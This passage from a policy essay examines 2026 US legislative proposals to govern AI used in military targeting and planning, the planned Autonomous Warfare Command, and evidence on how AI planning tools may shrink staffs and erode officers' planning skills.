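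The CSIS argument is most convincing here, because the same people are in danger whichever computer picks the truck. A July 2026 Just Security article favored a smaller change than CSIS did, with tighter definitions but no overhaul of the directive. It also expressed doubt that the current categories could handle different kinds of target groups or new platforms that use AI in new ways.

### The bills of 2026

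The most direct proposal for closing the gap is in a May subcommittee version of the House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, which would give the Pentagon a year to revise its policies, including Directive 3000.09. The revised policies would have to cover AI systems intended to "support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions" about the use of force. The bill lists operational planning, target development, engagement recommendations and weaponeering (working out which weapons, and how many, will achieve a desired effect on a target).

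Those activities are the third and fourth of the six decision steps, generating options and estimating results, so the provision would almost certainly cover the mosaic control system. Bryan Clark, who led the 2020 mosaic study, called the provision a "big change" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. He said that in conventional planning, many people with different expertise check one another's work, whereas it is almost impossible to understand how an AI system reached its decision. In 2020 he and his colleagues expected explanations to help with this problem, so he now seems more worried about it.

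The House provision leaves most of the substance to the Pentagon. Requirements for approval must be "appropriate and operationally responsive", and requirements for human intervention must be "realistic and combat-effective". The Pentagon could satisfy this wording with strict rules or very loose ones. The word "intended" could also exclude tools that were not intended for strikes but may influence them, such as a general-purpose chatbot that officers use to summarize intelligence.

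The reporting requirement may be the most useful part. The Pentagon would have to tell Congress twice a year, through 2032, which systems and uses it had reviewed and whether it had approved, restricted or suspended them. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* reports that in 2023 officials repeatedly declined to share information about specific weapons in connection with the senior review.

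The Senate Armed Services Committee's bill contains more detailed requirements, described in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Systems would have to allow human supervision, include ways to intervene or stop them, and keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. The Pentagon's operational testing office would check that they work against an enemy who adapts, although the administration has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. The bill would also ban AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon. But the committee still wants the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy and military AI.

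Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that the Senate bill would essentially prohibit lethal force by AI or autonomous systems without "appropriate levels of human judgment". In the House, Representative Barrett of Michigan proposed a similar limit on offensive lethal force in an *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*. Either measure would put the directive's main phrase into law, but violations would not be easy to prove unless the phrase were defined more clearly.

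Senator Mark Kelly's bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, is an attempt to supply one, and the Senate committee adopted substantial parts of it. The bill defines ultimate human responsibility as a person's ability to exercise "informed human agency". That person must understand the situation in which the weapon operates and be able to supervise or stop it and ensure that it complies with the law.

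But several of the bill's requirements, including the one for a way to stop the weapon, apply only "when appropriate given system design". A manufacturer could design a drone that receives no signals after launch and argue that a way to stop it wouldn't be appropriate for that design. There may be good military reasons to build such a drone, since an enemy can jam a radio link. Even so, it seems odd to let a weapon's design determine whether a rule meant to constrain that design applies.

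Senator Adam Schiff's *HALO Act* (2026) explicitly covers weapon systems that use AI to generate, prioritize or recommend targets or courses of action. It might still miss the mosaic control system, because it applies only to weapon systems. The House wording avoids that problem by covering AI that supports decisions about force, whether or not it is part of a weapon.

None of these provisions appears to have become law by early December 2026. The House committee approved its version of the 2027 defense authorization bill on June 4, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026), and the Senate committee finished its own on June 10. Both committees formally reported their bills on June 15. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* page links to House floor debate and amendments but lists no compromise text agreed with the Senate.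 POGO, a group that monitors government spending and conduct, called the bill "almost done" in an undated analysis.

The House and Senate provisions would work well together, because the House's would extend the policy to planning software and the Senate's would add more specific requirements for supervision and records. If a compromise kept only the Senate's, the Pentagon might have stronger rules for drones than for the software that sends them.

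### Flexible wording and firm rules

Flexible wording is useful when one policy covers so many weapons. A Patriot crew may have seconds to stop a ballistic missile, while planners can study an enemy headquarters for years. A rule that required ten minutes of human review for every target would keep the Patriot crew from firing in time and be too lenient for the planners. Reviewers can also follow a fixed rule without paying attention, for instance by leaving the target on the screen for ten minutes while they do something else.

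Supporters of flexibility also worry about falling behind. The Congressional Research Service notes that some senior defense leaders think the United States may have to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do. Retired Lieutenant General Bill Bender told Air & Space Forces Magazine that AI in mission planning "begs for legislative oversight, at a minimum", but he thought it would be hard to loosen restrictions quickly enough as the technology improved. His concern is reasonable, because a limit based on the error rate of this year's software could be far too strict for next year's. The concern applies less to rules about keeping records or naming a responsible officer, because better software doesn't make those rules obsolete.

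The main argument for firm rules is that outsiders can't tell whether the military has met the directive's standard of "appropriate" human judgment. The Pentagon decides what the word requires, reviews its own weapons and can keep the results secret. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal, accountability and security risks of autonomous weapons.

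The executive branch can also change a directive much more easily than a law. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* described the rewrite as central to a dispute in Washington over whether the government has adequate safeguards for using AI in attacks. A week after the president ordered the rewrite, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the danger a hasty revision posed to American and allied troops. He asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks if it sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment. The friendly-fire cases with Patriot and Aegis show that soldiers have their own stake in these rules.

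Firm rules on human review would probably burden planned attacks less than their opponents fear. US forces struck about 340 targets a day in Iran. Ten minutes of review for each would take about 57 hours of work a day, or roughly seven people on eight-hour shifts, which a military operating at that scale could surely provide. The rules could exempt urgent defense, much as the directive already exempts it from senior review.

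But ten minutes with an outdated label may produce no better decision than one minute with it, as the school strike in Minab suggests. A rule requiring records would help more. Software could log how long each reviewer had, what information was on the screen, which alternatives the software had left out and how often the reviewer said no. The Pentagon could keep a flexible standard, and investigators could still check whether 20 seconds had been typical. Kelly's bill comes close to this by requiring records of operators' actions as well as the system's logic. It would also collect reports of cases where a system selected a target contrary to the commander's intent, even if nobody fired.

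### The Autonomous Warfare Command

The Pentagon is planning a new headquarters for the forces this policy governs, while the policy itself remains unsettled. Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command on September 30, 2026. It would be the military's 12th combatant command (Peniston 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). Combatant commands, such as CENTCOM, direct forces from several services. Each service would also set up its own component of the new command (Myers and Tucker 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

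An internal Pentagon memo of November 30 set the first deadlines for the Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that the Pentagon plans to send the president its choice of commander by January 7 and to have the headquarters in initial operation by October 1, 2027. A new combatant command requires authorization by law, but according to the memo, the defense secretary could delegate the authorities already available if Congress didn't act.

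The Senate bill provides for a similar command for robotic and autonomous systems. The Senate Armed Services Committee says the bill permits the command, while the Arms Control Association says it requires one. According to the association, the command would be responsible for preparing forces, for joint training and doctrine, and for making different services' systems work together. If regional commanders continued to direct the forces in combat, they would still set the tasks and choose the plans, and the new command would mainly change who prepares the drones and the people who use them.

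That could still affect the division of labor. Suppose software replaces an Army drone with a Navy one during an attack. If the two services have trained their officers differently, the officers may disagree about whether the original approval still covers the strike. A single command could set the same rules for every service, including how long an approval lasts and which changes require a new one. The command's approved mission, as Vincent quotes it, emphasizes building cheap uncrewed systems quickly and in large numbers, and doesn't mention human judgment.

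The directive would also need an amendment to fit the new command. The 2023 text requires the military departments, the defense agencies and US Special Operations Command to design weapons that allow human judgment, certify that operators are properly trained, and submit weapons for senior review. Other combatant commanders have narrower duties, mainly to use weapons in the ways the Pentagon has tested and approved. Hegseth wants the Autonomous Warfare Command to have "service-like authorities". If it gets them but the Pentagon doesn't add it to the directive's list, it could buy drones and train their operators without the same written duties as the services.

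## Staffs and commanders' expertise when machines do the planning

The mosaic proposal would also change how many people help a commander plan. Clark and colleagues expected the control software to let "very junior leaders with minimal staff" manage their forces when jamming cut them off. Software that can do this can also do much of a general's planning, and some officers and researchers want to use it to shrink headquarters at every level. A small headquarters is harder for an enemy to find, but it gives fewer officers the chance to learn how to plan.

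### What else a staff does

A US Army headquarters divides its staff into sections for personnel, intelligence, operations, supply and other subjects. These sections write plans and look for flaws in them. When a staff plays through a course of action on a map, the intelligence officer usually plays the enemy and tries to defeat the plan. A good intelligence officer would also question the island captain's assumption that there was only one missile truck, which her software accepts without checking.

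Staff sections also keep specialist knowledge. A supply officer who has spent two years with a brigade may know which trucks will break down on a long march, even if the records, which are the planning software's only source, list them all as ready.

Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, write that good staff officers "own" a problem. They treat the outcome as if it affected them personally, because their advice shapes the commander's decision and soldiers have to live with the result. Wilcox and Metcalf want whoever briefs a plan to understand it and answer for it, even if AI helped write it.

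Staff jobs also train future commanders. Army officers move between staff and command posts, so a captain who drafts plans for a colonel learns to judge the plans that others will one day draft for her. If a headquarters has 100 planning posts and officers spend two years in each, 50 officers leave with planning experience every year. If software reduces the posts to 20, only ten do. An army that needs 25 experienced planners a year for senior jobs could choose the best 25 of the 50, but with only ten it would leave 15 jobs unfilled.

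### Twenty people instead of two thousand

The best-known evidence for smaller staffs comes from the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which helped develop the Maven Smart System through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Probasco (2024) reports in *Building the Tech Coalition* that the corps matched the performance of the 2003 Iraq invasion's targeting cell, which many people consider the most efficient in US military history. The corps did so with roughly 20 people in its cell, compared with more than 2,000 staff in 2003.

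Without Maven, people collect images, request permission to fire and match weapons to targets by hand. Maven highlights images for analysts to review, then passes each request from the analysts to the people who choose targets, then to the firing units, and finally back to analysts who check the damage. In the exercises, people still set the tasks, chose the targets and approved the strikes. The corps had satellite data and a working network, so its cell was much better connected than a mosaic commander might be.

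The comparison has several weaknesses. The corps was firing at practice targets, while the 2003 cell was fighting a war. Probasco interviewed unnamed members of the corps, Pentagon officials and contractors, and gives neither a source for the comparison nor the measure of performance behind it. The 20 people worked in the cell itself, while the 2,000 may include people who supported the earlier cell from elsewhere. The 20 also presumably don't include engineers from the companies, at least 21 of them, that helped develop the software. The claim has also changed in retelling. In Sandboxx News' *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*, Maven's chief architect at Palantir speaks of 2,000 "intelligence officers" reduced to 20.

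Even if the reduction was tenfold rather than a hundredfold, it would be very large. But it applies only to targeting, which is one of a headquarters' jobs, and the Army may use the savings to work faster. Its leaders hope to make 1,000 decisions an hour on whether to choose or dismiss targets. If a cell of 20 people made them all, with one person on each, every decision would get 72 seconds, which leaves little time to ask a colleague for a second opinion.

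The exercises also showed why expertise still matters. Soldiers noticed that the image-recognition software performed worse as the weather changed, and worked with the developers to improve it. They could do this only because they had a good idea of what it should have found.

### AI on the planning staff

Trials at the US Army War College in July 2025 were less encouraging. In a wargame about the Pacific, one team had access to Donovan, a Scale AI system that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o. The organizers discouraged the team from using it at the start because of lessons from earlier trials, but the team asked it for solutions as soon as the rules allowed. According to Wilcox and Metcalf, Donovan's plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources, and the players took 30 minutes to realize this. Even then, one of them defended the plan by saying, "The machine said it was okay." The team nearly lost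 the game because of the delay.

In another exercise that month, students training as Army strategists had to propose a US response to a Chinese cyberattack. The scenario didn't mention Taiwan, and neither the students nor Donovan raised it. The lead facilitator noticed the omission and said student proposals had been leaving Taiwan out since it became less prominent in the news. A headquarters loses this kind of memory when people who have seen many earlier plans are gone.

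Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that generative AI is incapable, by design, of the reasoning that unprecedented situations require. They call their evidence anecdotal, and one exercise can't support such a broad claim, especially since the students missed Taiwan too and AI models have improved greatly since GPT-4o. The exercise better supports the conclusion that people and software given the same briefing can share a blind spot.

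The Army's Next Generation Command and Control, which the 4th Infantry Division began testing in 2025, would replace many separate command-post programs with shared data and applications. This could spare officers from copying information between screens and help a staff spread out. But faster data sharing isn't evidence that a smaller staff would still catch a bad plan. To test this, the Army could give staffs of different sizes the same flawed plan and compare how often they find the flaw.

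### Designs for a smaller staff

Jensen and Strohmeyer (2025), in *Rethink Napoleonic Staff*, a report for the think tank CSIS, argue that American staffs still resemble Napoleon's and have become too slow. In Defense One's *AI is about to reshape command structures* (2025), Jensen adds that staffs have grown to handle more information, and that their sprawling command posts make good targets for missiles and drones. The CSIS report offers three designs built around AI agents:

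- **The Networked Staff** keeps today's sections but makes them much smaller and gives each one an agent. The intelligence agent might predict an enemy attack and pass the prediction to the artillery agent, which drafts a plan for the guns. People review the agents' conclusions before they reach the commander. The design could fail if the links between agents break.
- **The Relational Staff** replaces the sections with competing teams of agents. A commander might ask one team to plan a defense and another to plan an attack that spoils the enemy's preparations. Each team runs through a whole planning cycle in seconds, and the commander chooses. An inexperienced commander would struggle to ask the right questions.
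- **The Adaptive Staff** has a small group of people who guide a planning agent. Other agents keep revising its plans as supplies, the readiness of units and estimates of the enemy change.

Jensen and Strohmeyer had ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude evaluate the designs against a Chinese blockade, missile campaign and landing. The consensus choice was the Adaptive Staff. Experienced officers helped develop and test the ideas in three workshops, but the ranking came from language models judging staffs built around language models. This is a reasonable way to choose a design to test, but it's poor evidence that the design would work in a war. According to *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, CSIS's summary of the report, the Pentagon's AI office supported the research, and Strohmeyer works for Scale AI, which makes Donovan. He and Jensen recommend several years of wargames in which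 competing staff designs face the same threats.

They also want officers who can check the agents' recommendations and take over when networks fail. Such officers would be hard to train, because the software would do the work through which officers now learn to plan.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about industrial plants. Designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the parts they couldn't automate. An operator has to watch the machine and take over when it goes wrong. Taking over may require more skill than the routine work did, since something unusual has happened, but the operator has had less practice. Bainbridge also pointed out that the people supervising the automatic plants of her day had learned by running plants manually, and that their successors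 would not have that experience.

The problem gets worse as the software becomes more reliable. If the island captain plans two operations a week and her software fails once in every 100 plans, she will have to plan without it about once a year. If engineers make the software ten times more reliable, she will have to do so about once a decade, probably when jamming or bad data has also made the situation harder to understand. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training people, which may be unwelcome to an army that buys planning software partly to save on staff.

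Patriot crews who rarely had to question their software had this problem in 2003. A planner would usually have more than a minute to recover, but would also have much more to work out.

### What researchers have measured

The most discussed measurement of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI can mark suspicious spots on the video. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported on 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland and 1,443 colonoscopies performed without AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of patients before their clinics introduced AI for routine use, and in 22.4 percent afterward, when they worked without it. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, treats the drop as a signal that needs further testing, because a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes.

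*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarizes the published objections. The patients before and after differed in ways that affect how many adenomas a doctor will find. The study didn't report how long the doctors spent looking. The number of adenomas per colonoscopy and the detection of advanced growths also didn't decline significantly, though one might expect them to if the doctors had become less skilled.

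A larger Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least five millimeters in 28.3 percent of patients before AI and 27.2 percent after it. Given the margin of error, the later rate could be anywhere from about 23 to about 31 percent, so a modest loss is possible. A loss as large as the one in Poland would be just outside that range, though the two studies counted different growths. AI made no clear difference to these doctors' results while they used it, so they may never have relied on it much.

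The seven less experienced doctors found more polyps with AI, but their improvement was no longer statistically clear once they stopped using it. Three of them performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final phase, which makes their results less certain. A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues had more positive results. According to the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved even when they worked without AI, while weaker ones neither improved nor declined. The study covered a single center, and its team included developers of the AI system.

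Officers who learn to plan with AI from the beginning may never acquire the skill themselves. *Brainrot* (2026) describes a study by Shen and Tamkin of 52 novice software engineers. Those with access to AI understood the concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, especially if they used the AI passively. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who asked a simulated AI for help with logic puzzles did worse after the researchers took it away. Their skill was more closely related to how much reasoning they had kept doing themselves than to how often they asked for help. Some of this may be because people who find puzzles hard have more reason to ask.

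### From colonoscopy to planning

Together, the medical studies show that skill loss is possible but not inevitable, though they offer little basis for estimating how large it would be among military planners. Looking for polyps is a visual task that a doctor repeats hundreds of times, and a clinic can count the results. Planning is open-ended group work, and its results are harder to judge because a good plan can fail if the enemy gets lucky.

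A staff officer may write only a few full plans a year, so software has less practice to take away, but each plan it takes over could be a larger share of her experience. A decline in her skill would also be harder to notice. A clinic can see that a doctor is finding fewer adenomas, but an officer's plans may keep looking good because the software writes them.

The medical evidence closest to planning concerns how well people use AI, not what happens when they lose it. In a randomized trial that Sánchez describes, doctors working through written cases scored 76 percent for diagnostic reasoning with access to GPT-4 and 74 percent without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. If officers respond the same way, a small staff with an excellent machine planner won't necessarily produce excellent plans.

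The Army could measure skill loss directly. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) proposes comparing how well people decide after losing an algorithm with how well they would have decided if they had never had it. The Army could randomly choose half of a group of similar staffs to use planning software for a year, then have all of them plan an operation without it. Evaluators who didn't know which staffs had used the software could score the plans.

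### More time and more practice

Besides freeing commanders from tactical detail, planning software could give their staffs more time for judgment. In Defense One, Jensen expects staffs to spend less time on slides and routine estimates, and more on asking what could go wrong. This seems plausible, since formatting slides rarely makes an officer a better commander. But routine estimates are different, because an officer who repeatedly calculates a brigade's fuel may be learning how far the brigade can really go.

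The stronger argument is that software can provide far more practice than any staff gets now. Jensen and Kwon want simulated battles that give leaders "constant, iterated sets and reps". A captain who joins four large exercises a year could fight four simulated battles in an afternoon, against an enemy that behaves differently each time. She could also see the results of her mistakes at once, which real planning rarely allows. But in March 2025, Jensen and Kwon found that soldiers still had few chances to play tactical decision games that included AI.

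Practice of this kind helps only if the captain does the thinking. If she lets the software draft all four plans, she mostly practices approving them. Relying on software this way could also weaken its training. CSIS's *Building a Brain of the Army Through Professional Military Education* proposes using officers' work in classrooms and decision games to train AI agents. If the officers begin to copy the agents' answers, the agents will learn less and less from them.

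### Training to keep the skill

*AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, argues that the remedy for lost skill is, in principle, simply to restore the practice that AI replaced. For a staff, that would mean regularly writing whole plans without software. Wilcox and Metcalf also want officers to think about a problem before they consult AI, to see models fail as part of their own training, and to stop using AI whenever they no longer understand the plan.

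There is little evidence yet about which of these measures work. The logic-puzzle results support the general idea of preserving independent reasoning. But the War College team worked without Donovan at first, and a bad plan from Donovan still misled it as soon as it could ask for one. Teams may have to write down a complete plan of their own first, to compare with the machine's.

General education about AI may not be enough either. Jensen and Strohmeyer propose teaching officers statistics, computer science and how agents work. Yet in one trial that Sánchez reviewed, wrong advice from an AI model misled physicians trained in AI. The training may still have helped, since untrained physicians might have done worse. But an officer can know how models fail in general and still not notice that a particular plan needs more fuel than the brigade has.

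Regular planning by hand would take time, and commanders could easily cancel it when they were busy. An army could guard against this by including manual planning in the test a headquarters must pass before deploying. Evaluators might shut down the software without warning and require a workable plan within six hours. A staff too small to produce one would then learn in peacetime that it needed more people.

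### Captains and colonels

Software that helps a lieutenant plan also makes it easier for a colonel to supervise him closely. In the Marine Corps Gazette (2021), Colonel Mark Boone argued that two decades of live drone video and reliable communications had made senior officers used to intervening in small actions. "Decisions that should be made by captains are now being made by colonels," he wrote. Boone offered no data, and he also blamed the period's strict wartime rules for avoiding civilian deaths, which moved the authority to strike up the chain of command.

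AI would make it much easier for commanders to intervene. Suppose a colonel needs 20 minutes to learn enough about a captain's situation to overrule her, so he can do it three times an hour. If an agent summarizes each situation in two minutes, he can do it 30 times. He may also think he has better grounds. If the captain picks a plan that the software scores at 0.75 over one that scores 0.78, the colonel's screen will show the difference in scores but may not show her reason, perhaps that the pier in the other plan is rotten.

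A colonel should sometimes overrule a junior leader. The colonel may know that another unit needs the same drones, or that the proposed target is a school. But Matei and Reed warned that junior leaders get little practice making decisions if their seniors decide for them. If software also does the planning, junior leaders get little practice at that either.

Boone wanted battalions, companies and sometimes squads to have authority to approve strikes, and wanted exercises in which communications fail. Headquarters could also require a colonel who overrules a captain to record why. It could then cut communications halfway through an exercise and compare how captains performed after frequent interventions with how they performed after being left alone.
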